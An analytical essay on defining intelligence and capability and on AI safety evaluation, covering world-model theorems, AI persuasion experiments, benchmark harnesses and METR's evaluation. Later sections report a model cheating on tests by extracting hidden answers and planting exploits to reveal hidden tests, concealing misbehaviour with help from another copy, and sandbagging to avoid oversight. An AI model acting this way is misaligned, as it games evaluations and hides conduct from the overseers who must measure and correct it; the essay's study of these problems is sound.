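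People use the term "world model" for many things, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) stresses that a model need only capture what matters for its purpose. In the theorem, a world model is an estimate, for every state and action, of how likely each possible next state is.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and rules that never change. Every state must be reachable from every other, and the agent must be able to see which state it is in. A goal can be any series of sub-goals up to a certain length, or a choice between several such series. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least some fixed fraction of the best possible chance. The proof also assumes that the agent's choices aren't random. It assumes nothing about how the agent works or was trained.

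The proof recovers the model by offering the agent choices. Suppose a robot can press a button that opens a door 30% of the time. For its next ten presses, we let it choose between two goals, having the door open at most *r* times or having it open more than *r* times. Its first action shows which goal it has chosen. If *r* is 2, the door has a 62% chance of opening more than twice, so a perfect agent chooses that goal. If *r* is 3, the door has a 65% chance of opening at most three times, so the agent switches. It would switch at this point only if the door's chance of opening were between about 26% and 36%, so we can estimate that chance from the robot's choices alone.

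Longer goals give better estimates. The largest possible error is √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)s)), where p is the chance that the event happens, n is the number of sub-goals, and s is the agent's guaranteed success rate as a fraction of the best possible. For an event with an even chance, a perfect agent that can handle 51 sub-goals gives an estimate within 0.1 of the truth. An agent guaranteed only a quarter of the best possible success rate must handle 201 sub-goals to give the same accuracy. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If something happens once in a thousand tries, the same perfect agent's estimate could be off by about 0.006, six times the true chance.

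Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The recovered models still had a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see everything or that act partly at random, and shows that a narrower range of goals is enough.

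A second theorem by Richens and colleagues shows that if an agent only pursues goals it can reach in a single step, its choices don't let us narrow down any of the probabilities, even if the agent is perfect. It only needs to know which action is best, not how good that action is. A thermostat needs even less, because it has just one kind of goal. The same rule works whether the boiler takes ten minutes or three hours to warm the room, so we can't work out the warming time from the rule.

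This corrects an older result from cybernetics, the good regulator theorem, which people often take to mean that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it. According to Richens and colleagues, the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, the controller always responds to a given state in the same way. The controller could even do the same thing in every state, as a rock does, so counting this as a model would mean that a rock contains a model of the beach it lies on.

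The new theorem doesn't refute Block, because it concerns only what an agent would do. It therefore also applies to a giant table that lists an action for every goal and history. We could recover a model from the table even though the table never predicts anything. Richens and colleagues say they proved that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

But size matters here too, because a table would need at least one entry for each goal. With 20 states, there are 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, ways to choose ten states to visit in order. A model of an environment with 20 states and 5 actions needs at most 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities, and a planning method can use them to work out what to do for any goal. If a system of modest size succeeds at all ten trillion goals, it almost certainly isn't using a table. So breadth, which Legg and Hutter made part of their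 behavioural definition, is also evidence about how a system works inside.

### How the four systems fare

| System | Searches using an internal objective | Acquires new skills | Class in the hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | I or II |
| Rock | No | No | II |
| Bottle cap | No | No | II |
| Stockfish | Yes | No | II |

Requiring search gives the cleanest result because only Stockfish passes, with its scoring network serving as the internal objective. But this requirement excludes AlphaGo's policy network, and it would exclude a dangerous system that acted without searching.

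All four systems score zero on Chollet's definition. Stockfish's developers trained its network, so their training method acquired some skill, but the program that plays chess is only the result of that training.

The hierarchy gives the strangest ranking. A rock or a bottle cap warms up in the sun and stays warm for a while after sunset, so its temperature depends on past inputs. It follows the same equation as an RC low-pass filter, a simple circuit for smoothing signals, which Kagan and colleagues place in Class II. The rock and the bottle cap therefore rank level with Stockfish, whose rule for choosing moves stays fixed during play, and above a thermostat with no memory. None of these reaches Class III, the level required for agency, but a memristor that adjusts its own sensitivity does.

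We can't use the theorem about world models to infer what is inside any of the four, because none achieves a wide range of goals. Stockfish does contain a model of chess, since it works out the position each move would lead to. But its only goal is to win, so we have to read its code to find the model.

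## What a narrow definition of capability misses in advanced AI

A definition of intelligence strict enough to exclude the thermostat and the rock may also exclude an AI system that people have good reason to worry about. To judge how dangerous such a system is, assessors need to know its capability, meaning what it can do under suitable conditions. They can underestimate this if they count only humanlike abilities, consider only systems that search or only those that keep learning after training, or assess the model without the tools and other systems it works with.

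### Persuading people by volume

Persuasion seems to require understanding people. A good persuader listens, builds rapport and works out which argument will move a particular person. Someone who thinks language models lack this understanding might expect them to be bad at persuasion.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments involving 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI model, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI model about something non-political.

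The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for the best performers in most groups. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics and were paid to research them for about eight hours. Later, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The table gives each group's effect in percentage points, relative to the comparison group.

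| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last lead comes from the second experiment alone, while the others pool all three experiments. The debaters' improvement after coaching was too small to rule out chance.

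The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. It averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the models write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims closely predicted how far opinions moved. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

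These results don't settle whether the models understand people, but an assessor who insisted on settling that question first would have overlooked an ability that could already be measured. Even the slowed-down models matched some of the world's best debaters.

The fourth experiment tested behaviour as well as opinions. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by about 7p over the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, increased it by about 21p.

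In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was anyone's effect on donations. The participants were paid volunteers typing to strangers. The experimenters had disabled copying and pasting, which may have slowed the human persuaders, and speed mattered. The study still shows that a system can outdo experts at a human skill partly by doing something no human could, though it doesn't show that AI would beat a trusted friend or a politician in person.

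### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect such mismatches to be normal. They call typical human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI combines superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make. For example, an image classifier might perform well on a huge range of photos and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They point out that people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence.

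Chilson and Schwitzgebel still define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. The information requirement excludes the rock and the bottle cap but includes the thermostat and Stockfish, each of which has a very small range of goals. They accept that even the simplest entity that uses information will achieve some goal in some environment, and they regard generality as a matter of degree.

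Unlike Legg and Hutter, they deny that these abilities add up to a single number. We could list types of task, give each a weight and calculate that a system has an intelligence of 3.56, but an equally plausible set of weights would give a very different answer. They also think lists of tasks chosen to suit humans are unfair. A person can't detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their head, and almost all our plans would fail in the deep sea.

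This is the problem of weighting environments again, and no set of weights seems to be the correct one. But if one system does at least as well as another on every task an assessor cares about, and better on some, it ranks higher whatever the weights are. The choice of weights matters when each system does better than the other at something, as a calculator and a physicist do.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that, in testing, neither a bizarre mistake nor an excellent IQ score is enough to prove whether a system has broad ability. They also warn that too narrow a conception of intelligence could make us overlook a highly intelligent system that thinks in unfamiliar ways. They credit this point to the philosopher Susan Schneider, who argues that people who expect AI to act just like us before it surpasses us might be caught off guard.

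Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, trace a wider disagreement about risk to the same question. "Realists" think intelligence is one capacity that all systems have to some degree, so they worry mainly about a system that has far more of it than humans do. "Pluralists" think there are many capacities with no common scale, and they look for the dangers in each area separately. The persuasion results should concern both groups, because worrying about a machine that can change people's minds cheaply doesn't require believing in general intelligence.

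### Strong play without search

A definition that requires internal search excludes AlphaGo's policy network, which plays strong Go without a search tree. A more recent case is BT4, a chess network from the open-source project Leela Chess Zero, which can choose a move in a single pass through its 15 layers.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) says BT4 plays at grandmaster level when it works this way. The paper's match against a person is thin evidence for that. BT4 won all five games, but its opponent was rated a little above 2100, and the grandmaster title requires a rating of 2500. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), which builds on the same network, uses the word "master" instead. Either level is far above that of most chess players.

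Search contributed to BT4's skill during training. The network learned from games in which a search program chose the moves, and it learned to predict which moves the search would examine most. An assessor who looked only for search in the trained network could find none and underrate its skill.

A defender of the requirement might reply that such a network could have learned to look ahead somewhere in its layers. It might have, and *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) describes a chess network trained to do this without a separate search algorithm. But it is then hard to establish whether a system meets the requirement, even though its opponents can see how well it plays.

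### Models that no longer learn

Developers normally fix a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, before they release it. Under the causal test from Kenton and colleagues, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Most systems trained by reinforcement learning would do so only if someone retrained them, so the finished policy, like the thermostat, generally doesn't count as an agent.

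A narrow definition of capability makes sense for a simple robot that has learned to walk to a door. If we swap its left and right motors, it may walk into the wall forever. But some models with fixed weights can work out what their actions do as they use them. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, does this on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it.

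ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model invented a shorthand to keep track of where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. In one game, it recorded the turn number, its position, and that it was facing west and carrying nothing.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, had earlier recruited about 500 members of the public to play the games. On 96% of levels, Astra in its best-supported setup needed fewer actions than the median person who completed the level, and it needed about half as many on average. Before launching the test, ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more exploration than people.

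Whether Astra's policy changed during these games depends on what we mean by "policy". The complete rule that maps everything the model has observed to its next move stayed the same, but the way the model played a particular game changed as it learned. Kenton and colleagues say only that trained policies generally fail their test, so a model that can read about a change and respond to it may be an exception. An assessor who counted only changes to the weights would conclude that Astra can't learn, even though it learned new games in fewer moves than most people.

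Fixed weights are a limitation, because the model normally loses what it has worked out when a session ends, unless someone saves its notes. The games are also much tidier than the real world, with fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence.

### The model and what surrounds it

A model takes such a test inside a *harness*, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and in it the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations. The table shows Astra's scores at different settings for how much it reasons before acting.

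| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. Reasoning effort made a big difference in the Standard harness (though low effort did worse than none) and hardly any in the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

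The harness can also make progress between models look larger than it was. TNW admits that its early coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, without saying that Sol had used the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that preserving Sol's reasoning and condensing its conversations greatly raised its scores.

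ARC Prize now reports both scores because the Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, while the Provider Adapter score is a better guide to what Astra can do for a customer or a criminal. Neither has any reason to use Astra without the features its developer built, so someone assessing danger should pay more attention to the Provider Adapter score, which is the higher of the two.

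Tools can extend a model's abilities further. In another harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run code. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat, modelled the patrols and checked its predictions against what it saw. ARC Prize describes the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that its human players didn't even have a scratch pad. This difference matters for comparing Astra with people, but not for predicting what it could do in an office where it can run code.

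The system that matters may also be a group. Hundreds of AI agents that can message each other might break into a company's network by dividing up the work and sharing what they find, even if none of them could do it alone. An assessor who tested only one agent might learn little about what the group could do. Flint's example of a team of builders suggests treating the group as a system in its own right.

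### Outcome influencing systems

One response to these omissions is to adopt a much wider concept and sort out the differences later. *ball gravity has a downhill preference* does this with the term "outcome influencing system", which its author has argued for in several online discussions. The term covers anything that has preferences and capabilities and uses its capabilities to make the outcomes it prefers more likely. People, AI models, companies, governments, markets and social movements all qualify.

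The author avoids the word "intelligence" and divides capability into skill, knowledge and access to resources. By this definition, a village idiot with the password to an enormous bank account is highly capable, which is the right answer if we want to know what he could bring about.

Systems can overlap and contain each other. If two carpenters share a saw, each carpenter together with the saw is a system that can cut wood, and their family business is a larger system with its own abilities. A system's preferences may also differ from those of its parts, as when an employee helps a company automate that employee's job. The concept of a system therefore suits groups of AI agents, since a group may not tend towards what each member was told to do.

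A bottle cap also meets the definition. The author accepts that it wants, in some sense, to keep the water in, but considers its capability about as narrow as possible because it can't screw itself back on. The author is a little frustrated that the definition is so general, but would rather include too much and then study the differences than exclude the systems of interest.

The best reason to avoid a narrow definition of capability is that a system can be dangerous without being an optimiser. If designers or a training process have fitted it well enough to a harmful task, it can carry out that task without searching or learning, as a landmine does.

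A reader objected that outcome-influencing systems in general aren't the problem, since thermostats and much ordinary software are safe. The reader's concern was powerful AI models, which can do much more and whose behaviour is harder to control. The author replied that a system's preferences must match ours more closely as its capabilities grow, and that a thermostat is safe with temperature as its only goal because it can do so little.

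That reply seems right, but it depends entirely on the sorting, which nobody has worked out yet. The author admits having no way to say whether a system that can do A and B is more capable than one that can do A and C. The post about the ball also suggests that separating preferences from capabilities is even harder for large organisations than for neural networks. Another reader sensibly advised the author to show some benefits of the concept before promoting it.

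### Knowing which successes will carry over

Narrower concepts help us predict whether a system will succeed in new circumstances. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) trained a network to approximate the judgements of the chess engine Stockfish without using search. According to *Beyond Search-Imitation*, the network was rated 2895 against people on the website Lichess, but only 2299 in a tournament of chess engines. Ratings from different groups of opponents aren't directly comparable, but if these were on one scale, the lower-rated player would score only about 3% of the points on average against the higher-rated one.

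*Beyond Search-Imitation* suggests that imitating a search can fail because the training games come from players that search, while a weaker player without search gets into positions that those games rarely contain. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* also couldn't rule out that people would find weaknesses by playing the network repeatedly, since the network always makes the same move in the same position. Knowing that the network doesn't search would have given someone a reason to expect trouble against engines, which its rating against people didn't reveal. So whether a system searches is a poor test of its capability, but it can help us judge how far to trust a good result.

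The human pattern of abilities can help in the same way. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) describes Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, repeatedly failing at a task that involved proposing chess endgame positions. It had already loaded chess software that could have checked whether the positions were valid, but it didn't change its approach. The paper attributes this to missing metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking, which a struggling student might use to notice that a method isn't working. A later model may well do better on this task, but the diagnosis is still useful because, unlike a record of chess failures, it suggests other tasks where the same weakness might show up.

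Narrow concepts also help distinguish what a system aims at from what it merely affects. Kenton and colleagues argue that a system is trying to influence something only if it would behave differently if that influence stopped serving its purpose. Suppose a news app makes its readers angry, but would have chosen calmer stories if anger didn't keep people reading. The anger is then part of how the app achieves its goal, and it may find new ways to provoke readers after someone removes the worst stories. If the app would have chosen the same stories anyway, the anger is a side effect, and removing the worst stories may be enough.

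Seeing optimisation where there is none can lead investigators to look for plans that don't exist. In *ontology for ai cults and cyber egregores*, a discussion of groups that form around chatbots, one participant calls this the usual mistake and gives the example of a story in which OpenAI's GPT-4o wanted to survive and manipulated users into fighting for it. The participant thinks this could happen but mostly isn't what we see.

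Oldenburg and colleagues raise a related problem for pluralists. If any strategy that suits its surroundings counts as intelligent, every surviving species qualifies, and "a concept that applies to everything explains nothing". They suggest that other properties then become more useful, including how dangerous a system is to others. Someone who starts with the wide concept could also sort systems by danger, and would soon set aside trivial cases such as bottle caps.

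## Where measuring AI by results misleads safety assessments

Safety assessors mostly judge an AI system by what it can do, regardless of how it works inside. But the same test result can support very different conclusions about how dangerous a system is, and assessors can't tell from a behavioural definition of intelligence which one to draw.

### Definitions in official use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written for governments with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The European Union's AI Act similarly describes a general-purpose model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

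Both definitions rely on breadth, as Legg and Hutter's does. They exclude the thermostat, the rock, the bottle cap and Stockfish without anyone having to look inside them. As adopted in 2024, the Act also has one criterion that isn't based on behaviour. It presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Regulators can check this more easily than they can test a model on a wide range of tasks, but a later model might be just as capable after training that took fewer calculations.

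Developers also define danger by what a model can do. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage risks as their models improve. These frameworks commonly set capability thresholds, which trigger precautions when a model can do a specified dangerous thing. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement if, roughly, it can do AI research without human help. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

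A threshold like this lets a company act before people agree on what intelligence is. But someone still has to decide what counts as doing the dangerous task and whether a test shows that the model can do it.

### One model with three scores

METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, ran into this problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures skill at software tasks by the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Length here means the time a person would need, and eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) cautions that the time horizon isn't how long the model can keep running. To measure it, METR gives a model more than 100 tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day and records how consistently the model completes each one, according to Transformer's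 *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the horizon and *k* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 1/2. If *k* is 1 and *h* is 10 hours, the model should succeed at about 91% of one-hour tasks and 9% of hundred-hour tasks.

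Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests that METR would use to score its work. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic harness. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts.

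| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | None reported |

At 40 hours a week, 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of work, and 11,400 hours is about five and a half years. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

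How we score cheating can change the estimated time horizon. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks that each take a person 12 hours. It solves 40 properly, cheats on 40 and fails the other 20. If cheating counts as failure, it succeeds 40% of the time, which suggests a horizon below 12 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80%. If we discard the attempts where it cheated, the rate is 40 out of 60, or 67%. The last two rates suggest a horizon above 12 hours.

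The problem with the rock example also arises in this real measurement. We could make any behaviour look perfect by choosing a goal to fit it, and we can raise Sol's score more than twentyfold by changing the goal from "do the task as intended" to "get the task marked as correct". Unlike in the rock example, though, only a few goals make sense for a programming task, and METR had its standard rule before it tested Sol, so nobody chose the goal to fit the results.

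Each rule for scoring attempts in which the model cheated can still mislead. Sol may have been able to do some of those tasks honestly, so counting the attempts as failures could understate its skill. Counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. If a model cheats mainly on tasks it can't do honestly, discarding the attempts inflates its score, because most of them would otherwise have been failures. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

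How to score cheating on a test depends on the danger being assessed. Someone who wants to know whether a model could take over AI research should count cheating as failure, because stealing the answers to a test doesn't produce a better AI model. But cheating should interest someone worried about computer security, because finding and exploiting a flaw is a skill.

Assessors should therefore state the goal and the scoring rule before the test, and also report the results under other reasonable rules, as METR did. They can learn more by changing the test, an approach similar to the causal experiments that Kenton and colleagues proposed. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often models cheat. If a clearer instruction stopped the cheating, the model had probably misunderstood what the tester wanted. If the model understood the instruction and kept cheating,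 it would be hard to argue that it was pursuing the goal it had been given.

METR still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and didn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other test scores that OpenAI shared. This seems reasonable, but it is weaker evidence than a good measurement, because a trend can't reveal a model that departs from it. For an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. Even the top of that range was under six hours, so the estimate could support the conclusion that the model was a low-risk improvement on its predecessors. Sol's range was too wide, and varied too much with the scoring rule, to support a similar conclusion.

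(METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR reports that this didn't change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.)

### Reliable success if the model tried

The copy of Stockfish with its scores reversed searches for the quickest way to lose, even though it has the skill to beat a grandmaster. A tester who saw only its results would think it was a terrible chess player. Results depend on both a system's capability and its propensity, meaning what it tends to do when left to act, so a poor result can come from either.

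Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, offer a definition that tries to separate the two. They start with Kevin, who claims he can tell genuine Ming vases from forgeries. Getting one vase right could be luck, so an ability requires reliable success. But he may still have the ability if he fails in a badly lit room, so failure under one set of conditions isn't enough to rule it out.

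One might therefore say that Kevin has the ability if he reliably succeeds under some conditions. Harding and Sharadin think most people in machine learning use the word this way, but they argue that this definition is too broad. Kevin might have seen all these vases before and memorised the labels. Similarly, a language model told to answer "57" to every question will give the right answer when asked for the sum of 23 and 34, without doing any addition.

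Their own proposal is that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it *tried*. This seems to give the right verdict in three cases. The model that always answers "57" isn't trying to add, so its correct answer is no evidence that it can. A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison isn't trying to explain it, so its refusal is no evidence that it can't. The reversed Stockfish isn't trying to win either.

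It isn't obvious what "tried" would mean for a language model. When Kevin tries to spot a forgery, he intends to find one and makes an effort. Harding and Sharadin call language models non-agents, though they say that nothing depends on this, and they set out to express their account in deep learning terms. An assessor still needs evidence that a particular model tried on a particular test. If success is the only evidence, any failure can be attributed to not trying, and even a rock could be credited with the ability to play chess well.

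Philosophers have another objection to definitions of this kind. Someone terrified of spiders might easily pick one up if she tried, but be unable to make herself try. Many people would say that she can't pick up a spider, although the definition implies that she can. A model that refuses every request for help with a weapon could be in a similar position. For safety, it seems better to follow the definition and say that the model can help, because somebody might get at the knowledge by finding a prompt that gets around the refusals or by retraining the model to remove them.

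### Asking language models to build towers

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, found a way to measure how fully a model uses its abilities without having to define trying. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their score compares what a model achieves with what it could have achieved:

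goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

In an invented example, the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, and a model that fully used its ability to measure blocks would reach 18 cm. If the model builds a 17 cm tower, its goal-directedness score is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67. Another model might be so bad at measuring that it could reach only 16 cm. If it reaches 16 cm, it scores 1, although its tower is shorter. MacDermott and colleagues measured goal-directedness by how well a goal predicts a system's choices. Everitt and colleagues argue that approaches like that one don't separate goal-directedness from capability.

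Finding out what a model could have achieved is hard. Everitt and colleagues did it by testing the parts of each task separately. In their simulated world, blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, and a model can measure any block as many times as needed. Each reading is typically off by about 10% of the height. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block, and the experimenters recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations in which a builder made errors of the same size and built a tower from the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average height of those towers is the "full use" result.

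A second task was to divide the blocks into two towers of roughly equal height, which requires thinking through the possible arrangements. A third also required the model to build the towers one move at a time. At each step, a random action had a 20% chance of replacing the model's own, and an irrelevant Wikipedia passage had a 20% chance of appearing. The fourth combined all these difficulties. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs of each task for each number of blocks (three, four and five).

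Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and got 10.17 cm for one and 10.29 cm for another. The measurements had errors of about 1 cm, so that difference was almost meaningless. Averaging nine readings would have cut the error to about a third. The model wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but it built a poor pair of towers without taking them.

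Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to making full use of their abilities. GPT-4 and GPT-4o moved blocks almost perfectly when that was all they had to do, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the experiment measured something stable about them.

Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with the encouragement, it did much worse than its measuring ability would have allowed.

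To check whether the models were just losing track of a long conversation, the experimenters led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the work themselves, which suggests that the length of the conversation was not the only problem. The models may also have been pursuing a second goal, such as finishing quickly, which their training may have encouraged. Everitt and colleagues accept this possibility, since they measured only how far the models pursued the goal in the instructions.

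These models are now old, and stacking blocks is a narrow test. Everitt and colleagues also left out models that reason at length before answering, because those kept making up the environment's replies. The method should apply to newer models, but it has a limitation that matters for safety. It infers a model's ability from its performance on the parts of a task, so a model that holds back equally on the parts and the whole will appear less able but still score close to 1.

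### What a failed test can mean

A model can fail a test because it lacks an ability or because the tester didn't bring it out. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability *latent* if a suitable prompt or a change to the model's internal activity can produce it, and *absent* if the model would need further training. As we saw with GPT-6 Astra, the harness can make as much difference as the prompt. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) says that a single failure may come from ambiguous wording or from software that misread the answer, and recommends looking for consistent patterns across groups of similar questions.

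Better prompts and more questions won't help if the model is holding back on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites research in which models underperformed during evaluations, arguably to avoid modification or oversight. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. A thermostat can't tell a test from real use, because its rule takes in only the temperature.

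Capability (what a model can do) and propensity (what it tends to do) therefore need separate tests. To test capability, the tester should push the model as hard as possible, with the best tools, many prompts and, if the developer allows it, a version trained not to refuse. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of Sol, presumably for this purpose. Testing propensity means observing the model in ordinary conditions, without pushing it. If a model helps to build a weapon after a week of expert coaxing, testers learn that it has the ability, but very little about how it behaves with ordinary customers.

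Genuine, repeated success on an ability test establishes that a model has the ability, while failure leaves room for doubt. The reverse holds for propensity tests. A single lie to a user shows that a model will sometimes lie, but a thousand honest conversations can't establish that it never will.

METR's evaluation of Sol shows how hard it can be to assess a model's propensity to misbehave. METR focused on capability, which it considered the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models. It also noticed that Sol openly cheated, and OpenAI shared incidents in which Sol concealed misbehaviour, including attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported this behaviour, because that meant more serious problems would probably be discovered too. METR said it could become more worried if a future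 model behaved much better, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

Some results could still reassure METR. Good behaviour is weak evidence when a model knows that someone is watching, but stronger evidence when the developer can check it in other ways. METR wants developers to keep monitoring how their models behave inside the company, and to avoid training models on how their written reasoning looks, since that could teach them to conceal their intentions. It also says outsiders can't settle the question with a test before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

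### Novices in a biology laboratory

Even when a model's success on a test reflects its full ability and involves no cheating, it may not carry over to the situation the test represents. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evaluation gap". For example, language models do very well on written biology tests and outperform experts on some. Companies worry that such models could help untrained people make dangerous viruses, but a written test doesn't involve lab work, such as using pipettes and dealing with contaminated dishes, or a user who doesn't know what to ask.

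*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups, one of 77 who could use language models and the internet, and one of 76 who could use only the internet. The models were the best available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in the summer of 2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

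Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The experimenters told them what to achieve but not how to do it, and the participants had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The experimenters mainly measured how many participants completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

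Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). Chance could easily explain this difference. More of the group with language models succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but chance could explain that difference too.

So few people finished that the trial could reliably detect only a large effect. Before it began, the experimenters assumed success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they actually saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from all five tasks after the trial. They estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a small reduction in success and more than a doubling.

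Partial progress was more informative than the final results. A higher proportion of the group with language models reached 21 of the 22 steps that the experimenters tracked. A single pass mark can hide this progress, which matters for safety because someone with more than eight weeks might go on to finish.

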